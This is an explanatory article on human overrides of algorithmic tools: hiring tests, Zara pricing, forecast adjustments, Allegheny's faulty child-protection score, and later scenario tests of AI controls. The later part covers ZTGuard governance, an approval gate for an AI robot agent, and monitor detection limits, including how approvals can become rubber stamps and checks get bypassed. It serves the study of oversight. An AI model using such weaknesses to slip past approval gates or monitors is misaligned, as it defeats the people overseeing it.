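To study overrides, Hoffman and colleagues used data on about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. They count an exception each time a manager hires someone while a better-rated applicant goes unhired. The exception rate for a group of applicants is

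(Yh·Gn + Rh·(Gn + Yn)) / maximum possible exceptions

where Yh and Rh are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and Gn and Yn are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of seven greens, which makes seven exceptions. The most the manager could have made is 60, by hiring four reds ahead of 10 greens and 5 yellows, so the rate is 7/60, or about 12%. Dividing by the maximum prevents a manager from looking disobedient just because few green applicants applied. The average rate was 22%.

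A high rate could mean that a manager knows a lot about the applicants or that the manager chooses badly. Hoffman and colleagues separate these explanations with a model in which the manager's satisfaction with a hire is

(1 − k)·a + k·b

Here a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is the weight the manager gives b. Managers also receive a private signal of a, for example from an interview. Managers with better signals make more exceptions and better hires, while managers with a higher k also make more exceptions but worse hires. If k were zero for everyone, the managers who made the most exceptions should have had the best results.

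Managers who overruled a hiring test more often had worse results. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. After the test was introduced, hires stayed about 25% longer at locations with an average exception rate, but roughly 9% longer where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

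This study compares managers who often overrule the test with those who rarely do, so it has the weakness that the car-parts experiment avoided. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where that mistake is less likely.

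They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but who got a job there in a later month. If the manager had good reasons for an exception, the person hired first should have stayed longer. But when a red applicant was hired first, the greens who had been passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red hire, and the yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

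These checks make it hard to explain the pattern by private information alone. However, the managers could have favoured people with similar hobbies or honestly misread interviews, and the checks do not distinguish between the two. Feedback on how long past hires stayed might correct misreadings, but it would do less to reduce favouritism. The average also does not show that everyone who overrode the software often chose badly. Among the bail judges, the more skilled ones overrode the algorithm about as often as the others.

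### Why Zara's managers kept their old rule

Many of the overrides at the clothing chain Zara came from a habit that managers had formed before the software was introduced. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the managers who set prices for each country's end-of-season sales. A system recommended prices to maximize revenue, and in a 2008 pilot in two countries it increased sale revenue by 5.8%. Zara expected managers to follow it willingly because their bonuses rose with revenue.

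In the winter 2010 sales, managers responsible for countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61% of the software's price recommendations, and managers responsible for franchise countries followed 46.4%. When managers overruled the software, they usually set a lower price than it recommended. The median recommendation was no further price cut that week, but the median cut that managers made was about 20%.

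Before the system arrived, managers usually cut a price when the stock looked unlikely to sell out before the end of the sales. They aimed to sell at least 90% of it. That aim can conflict with maximising revenue. Suppose 100 dresses are left, and 70 would sell at €20 or all 100 at €12. The lower price would bring in €1,200 instead of €1,400. A mistaken cut was costly because Zara's rules did not let managers raise prices again during the sales.

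Managers appear to have kept following the old rule. In countries with Zara-owned stores, the probability of departing from the recommendation rose by 2.3% with each additional week the stock would take to sell out, and by 6.8% with each additional price the manager had to set. Under the old rule, managers had often given different groups of products the same price to have fewer decisions to make. Franchise managers, by contrast, tended to rely slightly more on the system when they had more prices to set.

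Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen, while still letting them override the system's recommendations. The old display emphasised stock and speed of sales, so the company first added the revenue measure that the system was built to maximise. This had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. Zara later added a reference point that showed whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, and revenue also rose.

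The pilot and the later rise in revenue suggest that the advice was better than the managers' own choices, which the 2010 adherence figures alone could not have shown.

### When managers improve on the software

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on spare parts, in which merchants at a retail chain could change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

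The results may differ from those of the earlier experiment because the merchants were adjusting a number, which can be partly right, instead of vetoing a decision. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix sets out when a change to a forecast improves its accuracy. Let ε be the software's error and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the new error is

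var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

If merchants' adjustments barely change the average error, they improve the forecast only when cov(ε, η) is below −½·var(η), where ε is the software's error and η is the adjustment. The adjustments must offset the software's errors reliably enough to make up for the noise they add.

Someone with useful knowledge can make a forecast worse by adjusting it too much. Suppose software forecasts are always off by 10 units, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their average squared error is 100. A merchant moves each forecast by 8 units, in the right direction 60% of the time. The error becomes 2 units when the merchant is right and 18 when the merchant is wrong, and the average squared error rises to 132. If the merchant moved each forecast by only 2 units, the average squared error would fall to 96.

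The merchants in the experiment easily passed this test. Their adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the software's errors, so they reduced the variance of the error by about 1,768.

The merchants' changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for products from small ones, but without a statistically significant gain in forecast accuracy. A company that judged its merchants by accuracy alone would have missed this benefit. The choice of measure matters in the other cases too. Zalando's managers brought in revenue that a profit figure doesn't reflect, and recruiters might accept a worker who would leave sooner but be more productive. Hoffman and colleagues tested that possibility with data on about 62,000 workers and found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour.

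Other studies also find that people do best where the software has little relevant data. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a thesis that includes a field experiment, found that a model usually set more profitable prices than salespeople did, but that human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

Across a wider range of companies, the average benefit of adjusting forecasts is modest. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved forecasts for just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse.

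### Allowing overrides only where they pay

If good and bad overrides follow a pattern, a company can allow some and block others. In the 2025 experiment, the pattern depended mostly on how much money a product made. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the gross margin each had earned in the previous year. The top fifth accounted for 97% of the total gain from the merchants' changes, and the top three-tenths for 107%. The second figure exceeds 100% because changes to some lower-ranked products lost money.

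The merchants did not focus on the products where their changes helped most. Among established products, they changed the forecast for about 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. Limiting them to the top 30% of products by margin would have saved a lot of work and, on these figures, slightly increased profit. New products would probably need an exception, since the merchants' changes were especially useful for those.

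Zalando's experiments support a filter that checks each override separately. The company could compare the predicted margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price, and block the change if it ranks poorly. This requires no new software. But the prediction comes from the company's own forecasts, so the filter could also block a manager who has spotted a trend that isn't reflected in them.

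George Mason University's account describes a third approach for the car-parts retailer, in which buyers would choose which products the company sells and the software would decide which stores stock them. Buyers' contacts with suppliers help most in choosing products, and this split would leave them with far fewer decisions to make.

In hiring, a firm could cap the number of exceptions or restrict the managers who make the most. Hoffman and colleagues warn that this could demoralise managers and would stop some who have valuable information from using it. They also expect discretion to be more useful in skilled jobs, where a test measures less of what matters, and where managers work with the people they hire and can learn from their mistakes.

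Any rule for allowing or blocking managers' overrides can become outdated as the software improves or the managers learn. A retailer could keep checking the rule by ignoring a small random share of the overrides it would normally allow and accepting a small random share of those it would normally block. If it never accepted any of the blocked overrides, it would not find out that it was blocking good decisions.

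## Child-protection screeners and a faulty risk score

In August 2016, call screeners at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began to see a computer-generated risk score for most reported families. Over the following months, a technical fault made many scores wrong. The screeners still sent most high-risk families for investigation, including those whose scores were far too low. Their freedom to override the score seems to have limited the damage from the fault, whereas most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm.

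### The hotline and its score

The hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a screener decides whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending a social worker to investigate, or screen it out. The county must investigate reports of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Screeners therefore have a choice only about other reports that a child is at risk.

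The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps screeners make these discretionary decisions. It uses hundreds of pieces of data about the people named in a report, including past contact with child welfare, criminal records and use of public benefits. In the first version, one model estimated the probability that the county would place a child outside the home, and another estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score that any child in the family received from either model.

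For most calls, the tool gives a score without telling the screener what to do. In the first version, if any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still screen the family out, but only with a supervisor's approval. Screeners needed no approval to investigate a family with a low score.

A county might want a second signature for overrides in only one direction because missing a child in danger can do far more harm than a needless investigation. Screening out a high-scoring family risks the worse mistake, so, as with the bank's loans, that override has to be right much more often to do more good than harm.

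The tool was still in use in October 2026. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says staff use the score alongside their experience and its purpose is to "support, not replace, professional judgment". A second version replaced the first in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). A methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), lists changes to the outcomes the tool predicts, the data it uses and the policy around it. The research on the fault therefore concerns an older version.

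According to a county brief from the Department of Human Services (2024), the model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years because of serious safety problems. The web page describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. The two can differ because a child may suffer harm that no court hears about.

### What the fault changed

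In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied calls made from the tool's launch until December 2017. Some of the database queries that supplied the model had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long record could look like a family with none. The researchers compared the values the model had used with values recalculated later to work out the score each screener should have seen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

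The recalculated scores are an imperfect standard. Records change as a case develops, and staff may identify a different person as the perpetrator, so some differences between the two scores are unrelated to the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

In their follow-up two years later, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) report counts for 10,946 calls after the launch. The displayed score matched the recalculated one in only 22% of calls. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most of the errors were small, with only 10% of cases off by more than 5 points, but the effect on the flags was larger.

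| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool failed to flag 69% of the calls it should have flagged, so a screener could have dismissed those calls without a supervisor's approval. It wrongly flagged only 41 calls. The fault therefore provides much better evidence about whether screeners notice danger the tool misses than about whether they resist its false alarms.

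### How screeners responded to wrong scores

Screeners treated calls with the same displayed score differently, which shows that they were not simply following it. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners sent almost 60% of those with understated scores for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, more than half of those with understated scores received services, compared with 15% of the others.

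For calls that should have had a flag, screeners also investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The screeners' decisions changed when the tool arrived, which suggests that they did not achieve this by ignoring it. Fogliato and colleagues found that the investigation rate for calls whose recalculated score was high enough for a flag rose from 65% before the launch to 77% after it, while the rate for other calls fell from 61% to 49%. They found no similar shift between 2015 and the first part of 2016. Most of the calls with missing flags still had fairly high scores, which may have been enough to alert the screeners.

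The results for false alarms are weaker. In the first study, screeners investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that screeners could recognise false alarms. But if the 57% came from about 41 calls, as the later counts suggest, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 72%.

The follow-up study compared the wrongly flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate the flagged calls, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but both are consistent with automation bias. The two studies are compatible if a false flag makes an investigation more likely than no flag would, but less likely than a correct flag.

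### What the screeners had to work with

The screeners had information that did not depend on the faulty queries. They heard what the caller reported, and they could open the county's data system and read the family's record. If the model failed to count past referrals, a screener could still find them. This made a wrong score easier to correct than if the score had replaced the record on the screen.

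The screeners also had time to look at the record and experience in reading it. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well. They couldn't answer this because their study ended less than a year and a half after the tool's launch.

Screeners had the authority to act on what they found. They could investigate a low-scoring family without approval, which was the override needed to correct most of the wrong scores. They needed approval to screen out a flagged family, but they could get it, since about a third of flagged calls were not investigated.

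The supervisor's signature probably contributed least to correcting the fault. The tool did not require one for most of the calls it should have flagged, yet screeners investigated those calls at the usual high rate. Where the tool required one by mistake, this may have discouraged screeners from rejecting a false alarm. The signature may still be useful when the tool works properly, but these studies did not test its effect separately.

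The tool did not show the reasons for its scores or the inputs behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have discovered the fault if they had seen the inputs. They also warn that screeners might have trusted a neat summary of the record and stopped checking the original. A county that relies on screeners to correct individual decisions still needs another way to notice that the system is broken.

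### An accident is a poor experiment

The fault affected families with longer records more, because a false zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is zero. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from the data about each family, but neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

The families with understated scores may have been at higher risk than others with the same recalculated score. Fogliato and colleagues found that these families' odds of being investigated were about 1.7 times those of families with correct scores, after adjusting for the recalculated score, the type of allegation and the screener. If the families had differed only in the score shown to the screener, a score that was too low should not have made an investigation more likely. The screeners were probably responding to signs of danger that even the correct score did not capture.

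The findings are good evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they could tell when it was wrong. Screeners who gave the score little weight and judged each call on its facts would have produced much the same pattern. An organisation could tell these explanations apart by inserting errors into the scores at random, but doing so with real reports of child abuse would put children at risk.

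Agreement with the recalculated score also does not show that a decision was right, because that score is only a prediction. The share of families who receive services is a better check, but it depends on decisions by the same agency and covers only families that screeners chose to investigate. Outcomes are missing for families that were not investigated, as they are for jailed defendants.

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The second measure is imperfect because harm can go unreported and a worried teacher can report a child who is safe.

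### Racial disparities with and without screeners

A tool trained on past child-welfare records may reproduce any unequal treatment in those records. Fogliato and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of calls, starting with the highest displayed scores.

| Share of calls investigated | Before the tool | Screeners with the tool | Tool alone (estimated) |
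|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 percentage points both before and after the launch, but the tool alone would have made it 15 points. It would also have made the gap between neighbourhoods 11 points instead of 1. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) also concluded that workers had reduced the tool's racial disparities.

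Fogliato and colleagues found that calls involving a Black child were more likely to lead to an investigation than other calls with the same score, both before and after the launch. The overall racial gap in investigations was still smaller than it would have been under the tool alone, because the tool tended to give calls involving a Black child higher scores and screeners did not follow the scores closely.

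*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an article by the research group GroupLens, describes a worker who discounted part of a family's record. The worker checked criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents abused drugs, and considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant. If past policing fell more heavily on Black families, ignoring old convictions would narrow the racial gap in investigation rates. It could also discard useful information, and comparing investigation rates cannot show whether it made children safer.

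### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, used hospital records to measure harm in a trial of a similar tool. These records improve on the agency's own data because they come from outside the agency and cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

The trial took place in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years, based on the family's history but not the new allegation. The teams could see the scores for about half of the households, chosen at random. Using the score was voluntary, but the teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

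Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injury by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not the way of combining them. Counting the relevant visits instead gave a less certain result (p = 0.100), so the evidence of benefit is encouraging but not conclusive. An earlier abstract by Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injury admissions.

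The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Children they screened out with the tool's help later had fewer of the hospital visits in the index than those screened out without it. With the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it.

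A manager looking only at how closely decisions matched the scores might have missed the tool's effect. Grimon and Mills suggest that it spared the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. When the score was available, the teams' notes more often contained words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, including those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes.

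Like the Allegheny screeners, the Colorado teams knew the new allegation, could look up nearly everything the model used and had full authority over the decision. Allegheny required a second signature for some cases, while the Colorado teams had to decide every case unanimously. The trial did not vary these conditions, so it cannot show how much each one helped.

It also did not directly test the value of overrides, because the teams made the final decision in both groups. The car-parts retailer could ignore its buyers' vetoes in some stores, but a county could not legally or practically let an algorithm alone decide which children to protect. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what the tool would have done alone and concluded that teams with the tool would probably do better than the tool without them. That conclusion relies on assumptions that the comparison between the two groups does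 not need.

The tool seems to have reduced racial disparity in the workers' decisions. Without it, the teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by at least half, but the changes were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper had reported a highly significant result, which the researchers traced to a software error.

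In a second trial, staff responded more directly to the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Reports measure safety less directly than injuries do, but both trials indicate that a score can help staff who keep the final decision.

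### When staff override to resist the tool

Elsewhere, some staff override a tool because they object to it or to its effect on someone. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in the United States, including officers who calculate risk scores for bail hearings. In Virginia, these officers can override the tool's recommendation if they give the court a written reason. Many also described informal ways of changing the result, such as adjusting the score's inputs.

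For example, Virginia's tool includes a question about whether a defendant is employed, which officers are trained to define as working at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he counted people whose work was off the books, because he thought the question was really about how they spent their time. He may have been using private information well or undermining a measure that predicts better when everyone applies it the same way. A log of formal overrides would not include his decision.

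According to Riley's review of earlier research, frontline workers may resist algorithms because they distrust the output, object to surveillance by managers or fear that the tool will make their jobs less skilled. They may also have no guidance on what to do when they disagree with it. Some police officers have ignored predictions of where crime would occur, and some have interfered with patrol-car antennas so that managers could not listen to them.

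Child-welfare workers can have similar motives. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that workers' reliance on a tool depended partly on what they knew about the family, their beliefs about the tool's limits, and pressure from their organisation. Workers also noticed when the tool predicted something other than what they were trying to decide. A screener worried about a child's safety tonight may reasonably give little weight to the predicted chance of a court-ordered removal within two years.

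If screeners override a score because they have better information, the county should protect their access to that information. If they override it because they distrust the tool or resent the monitoring that comes with it, requiring a supervisor's signature may only lead them to resist in ways that nobody records. Allegheny's screeners probably have less room to change a score than Virginia's officers do, because the Allegheny tool takes its inputs from county databases.

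## Scenario tests of controls on AI decisions

Researchers could not feed wrong scores to Allegheny's screeners on purpose, because the mistakes might have harmed real children. A scenario-based test avoids this problem by using invented people. Hospitals, for example, test prescribing software on fictional patients.

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 used constructed scenarios to test ways of governing AI. The controls mostly did well in the three that tested rules built into software. But in all four, scripts, random draws, a fixed rule or a language model made the decisions instead of real staff, so the results are much better evidence about the controls than about the people who would operate them.

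### Building a test for the loan desk

A bank could test the controls on its loan system in six steps:

1. Name the decision and the harm. Here the decision is whether to pay out a loan, and the harm is lending money to someone who will not repay it.
2. Write misuse cases, in which someone uses the system or its override in a way that is not allowed, and failure cases, in which the system, its data or a connected component goes wrong without anyone intending it.
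3. Fix the inputs, so that every run of a scenario presents the control with exactly the same facts.
4. State the required response before the test. A tester who decides afterwards may be tempted to accept whatever happened.
5. Run each scenario with the control and without it. If the harm doesn't occur in either run, the control did not prevent it.
6. Score each response against the requirement.

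The table gives one case of each kind, with invented figures.

| | Misuse case | Failure case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An underwriter overrides the refusal of her brother's loan and types "new contract seen" as the reason | The feed from the credit bureau breaks and returns zero missed payments for every applicant |
| Fixed inputs | Score of 540, cut-off of 600, loan of $20,000, no contract on file | Applicant with six missed payments, whose score rises from 540 to 655 because of the fault |
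| Without the control | The bank pays out | The software approves the loan and the bank pays out |
| Required response | No payment until a colleague has seen the contract, and a record of the attempt | No payment, and an alert to the team that runs the system |

The failure case resembles the false zeros in Allegheny's data.

A control that stopped every loan would prevent the harm in both cases, so the bank also needs scenarios in which the loan should go through, such as one where the underwriter has a genuine contract and no connection to the applicant.

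Scoring takes some judgement too. Suppose the control stops the brother's loan but keeps no record of the attempt. The bank has lost no money, but the underwriter can keep trying until something works. The control's final score will depend on whether the bank counts this as a pass, a fail or half a mark.

### Finding the cases in which the reviewer fails

A hazard analysis considers how the human reviewer could fail as well as the software, rather than assuming the reviewer will notice when the software goes wrong. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from industrial safety engineering, to analyse Avola, a welfare tool in a Dutch city. Avola applies the legal rules on benefits to an applicant's data and recommends a decision, but a caseworker makes the final decision.

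Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) first name the losses to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits. They then map who controls what and what feedback each person receives. They look for unsafe control actions, which include failing to act when needed, acting when not needed, and acting too early or too late. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could lead to a loss.

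These categories suggest at least three scenarios for the underwriter's override at the bank. The underwriter might leave a bad approval in place, overrule a good refusal, or spot a bad approval after the money has left the account.

In the Dutch city, one unsafe control action was a caseworker approving a wrong recommendation. De Troya and colleagues describe how this could happen when Avola checks government records that are out of date and recommends refusing someone who qualifies. The caseworker approves the refusal, believing that the software simply applies the law and so has no errors to catch. Caseworkers may also be short of time, and agreeing is less work because they may have to justify disagreement in writing to quality-assurance staff.

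The same error could remain after a complaint. The city passes complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case, who has already approved the decision. It also kept no error metrics for Avola. In its assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights, the city described errors as too marginal to quantify. If staff handle each complaint separately, they may not notice that several have the same cause and so may not ask the developer to correct it.

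The eight participants worked for the city, ombudsmen (public mediators) or civil society organisations. None were frontline caseworkers or benefit claimants. The analysis shows a plausible way for the review to fail, but not whether it has failed or how often it would. A city could use the analysis to write a test in which caseworkers receive a file with out-of-date data and a wrong recommendation.

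### ZTGuard and its scripted operators

In *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, Agbedo and Qu (2026) compared a governed procedure with scripted operators in 36 pairs of scenarios. An AI system had recommended changing the security rules on a computer network, and the decision was whether to do so. Such a change can go wrong if the wrong person makes it, if it reaches one firewall but not another, or if nobody can undo it.

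The procedure ran in a test environment called ZTGuard. The procedure treats the network as being in one of three states: Monitor, Alert or Enforce. Before changing the state, it checks who is asking, what evidence supports the change and whether the rules permit it. Afterwards it checks that every enforcement point has reached the new state, and restores the earlier state if one has not. The AI system can recommend a change but cannot make one.

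| Type of scenario | Number | Example of what it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal transition | 14 | A permitted change goes through |
| Guard failure | 10 | The procedure refuses a change that lacks authorisation |
| Rollback | 8 | The network can return to its earlier state |
| Convergence check | 4 | All enforcement points reach the same state |

Agbedo and Qu took the network traffic for 22 scenarios from two public datasets of attacks. They invented the data for the other 14 because the datasets did not include events such as failed connections to a firewall. Within each pair, the operators and the procedure faced the same starting state, traffic, recommendation and faults. The tests used simulations instead of real firewall products.

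The outcome was a score from 0 to 1:

Control = (T + A + C + R) / 4

Traceability (T) measures whether the log shows the network's move between states. Accountability (A) measures whether the log identifies the person or program responsible and includes the supporting evidence. Completeness (C) is the share of seven required fields that the log contains. Rollback (R) measures whether any necessary return to the earlier state finished within 60 seconds, and scenarios that needed no return scored 1.

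| | Scripted operators | Governed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 0.472 | 0.972 |
| Accountability | 0.694 | 0.972 |
| Completeness | 0.797 | 0.972 |
| Rollback | 0.917 | 0.972 |
| Mean control score | 0.720 | 0.972 |

The procedure scored higher in 26 pairs, tied in nine and scored lower in one.

The first three rows, which all measure record-keeping, account for about 94% of the difference in the mean. On rollback, the operators missed the 60-second limit in three scenarios and the procedure missed it in one. The operators also left the enforcement points in different states twice, which the procedure never did. The study is therefore mainly evidence that the procedure kept better records than the scripts did. Good records help an organisation find a bad decision later, but a control score of 0.972 does not mean that the procedure prevented 97% of the harm.

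The procedure scored worse than the scripted operator in only one scenario, and that result depended heavily on the choice of measure. Someone without authentication tried to move the network from Alert to Enforce. The procedure correctly refused but kept no record of the attempt. It scored 0 for traceability, accountability and completeness and 1 for rollback, for a total of 0.25, while the scripted operator scored about 0.71.

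The formula has no term for whether the change was right. A forbidden change with a perfect log would have received the full score, while the correct refusal received 0.25. Agbedo and Qu rightly count the missing record as a defect, because a security team needs to know who has been trying to get in. But a manager who saw only the score would think the procedure had handled the intruder badly.

The procedure's other imperfect result came from a test with a deliberately slow connection. The procedure took 121 seconds to restore the earlier state and the operator took 144, so both missed the time limit. Requiring a quick rollback cannot make a slow firewall respond faster. According to the published figures, the procedure got full marks in the other 34 scenarios.

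### What limits the ZTGuard result

The 0.720 figure partly reflects how the researchers scripted the operators. They used 13 cautious, 12 hasty and 11 ordinary scripts, and more careful scripts would have raised the operators' score and narrowed the gap. No live analysts took part, and real analysts get tired, learn from mistakes and ask each other for help. The test also left out administrators who override the procedure, which Agbedo and Qu say tests of real systems must cover.

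The choice of scenarios also affects the averages. Agbedo and Qu picked them to cover particular situations rather than drawing them at random from real network changes. If nine of the scenarios in which the procedure got full marks had been copies of the one with the missing record, its average would have fallen from 0.972 to 0.785 with no change to the software. The difference between the procedure and the operators was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this does not show that it would be as large in an ordinary month on a real network.

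The test also left out cases in which the AI system is confident but wrong, where a human override would be most useful. In the 22 scenarios that used recorded traffic, the researchers set the system's confidence according to the correct answer. Attacks received a value between 0.85 and 0.95, and harmless traffic received one between 0.15 and 0.45. The threshold for acting was 0.7, so the system's confidence was always on the correct side of it.

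Agbedo and Qu scored the operators and the procedure by different rules. For completeness, they averaged over all of an operator's log entries but looked only at the procedure's last one. If a log had two entries, the first with five of the seven fields and the last with all seven, an operator would score 6/7, or about 0.86, while the procedure would score 1. The accountability rule was looser for the operators, who got credit if any entry met it, so the differences did not all favour the procedure.

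Agbedo and Qu later applied part of the operators' traceability rule to the procedure, and no result changed, but they did not align the other rules. They also tried 286 ways of weighting the four parts, and the procedure's average lead ranged from 0.056 to 0.500. Its lead does not depend on equal weights, but reweighting cannot correct for measuring the two sides differently. They conclude that the procedure is useful under controlled conditions and do not claim that it is ready for real networks.

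### An approval gate with random approvals

An approval gate blocks an action until a person approves it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a simulation of an AI agent that controls a robot arm on a moving base. The agent proposes an action, such as picking up an object, and separate software decides whether the robot may carry it out. If people share the robot's workspace, medium- and high-risk actions also need a person's approval.

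The gate blocked every unapproved request, and when the researchers removed it, every such request went ahead. However, the simulation drew the approvals at random, so no person approved or refused any request.

The result shows that the researchers correctly built the rule "no approval, no action". This check matters because a gate that lets unapproved requests through is useless however good the reviewer is. But random approval does not separate safe actions from dangerous ones. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and the simulation approves half of each kind. The gate enforces the rule perfectly, but the robot carries out 50 dangerous actions and the gate blocks 450 safe ones. If a tired supervisor approved all 1,000 requests, the gate would still enforce the rule perfectly, and all 100 dangerous actions would go ahead.

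Qin and colleagues state this limit and leave the quality of human approval to a future study with real users. Other researchers have kept the scenarios fixed and let live participants decide. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), for example, all participants supervised the same simulated day of an agent's actions.

The robot study also tested the automatic checks. In 1,000 trials, the software stopped 490 of 507 unauthorised actions and none of the 493 authorised ones. There were no false alarms partly because the simulation's rules clearly separated allowed actions from forbidden ones. Qin and colleagues expect a real system to reject some legitimate actions. Staff would then have a reason, absent in the test, to look for ways around the checks.

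Once an action was under way, the software detected only 61.3% of violations, such as excessive force or speed. This figure mostly reflects the researchers' settings, which gave the monitor a detection probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the environment, an average of 60%. When they varied the setting from 0 to 100%, detection rose from zero to 96.4%. The study can show the effects of a given detection rate, but it doesn't establish what rate a real robot's sensors would achieve.

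The detection rate was lowest, at 24.8%, when a person came too close to the robot. The monitor was set to respond to this only in the environment that people were supposed to share with the robot, so it missed people who came too close elsewhere.

### An override that someone always uses

In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, Mushkani (2025) simulated what overrides could achieve in a city's power, heating and traffic systems. Under the proposal, an engineer on duty can stop an automated system for up to four hours if there is immediate danger. A city official can pause it for up to 72 hours if it is treating some residents unfairly or serving them poorly. A board with community members can suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm is serious and persistent.

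Each pause switches the system to a fallback that the city has tested in advance. For traffic lights, this is a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. Without a fallback, someone who stopped the automated system would have to improvise a replacement, and might cause more harm than the system had.

In the power simulation, the trigger is a ratio that compares customers who have medical or accessibility needs with everyone else:

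D = (share of protected customers' demand that goes unmet) / (share of other customers' demand that goes unmet)

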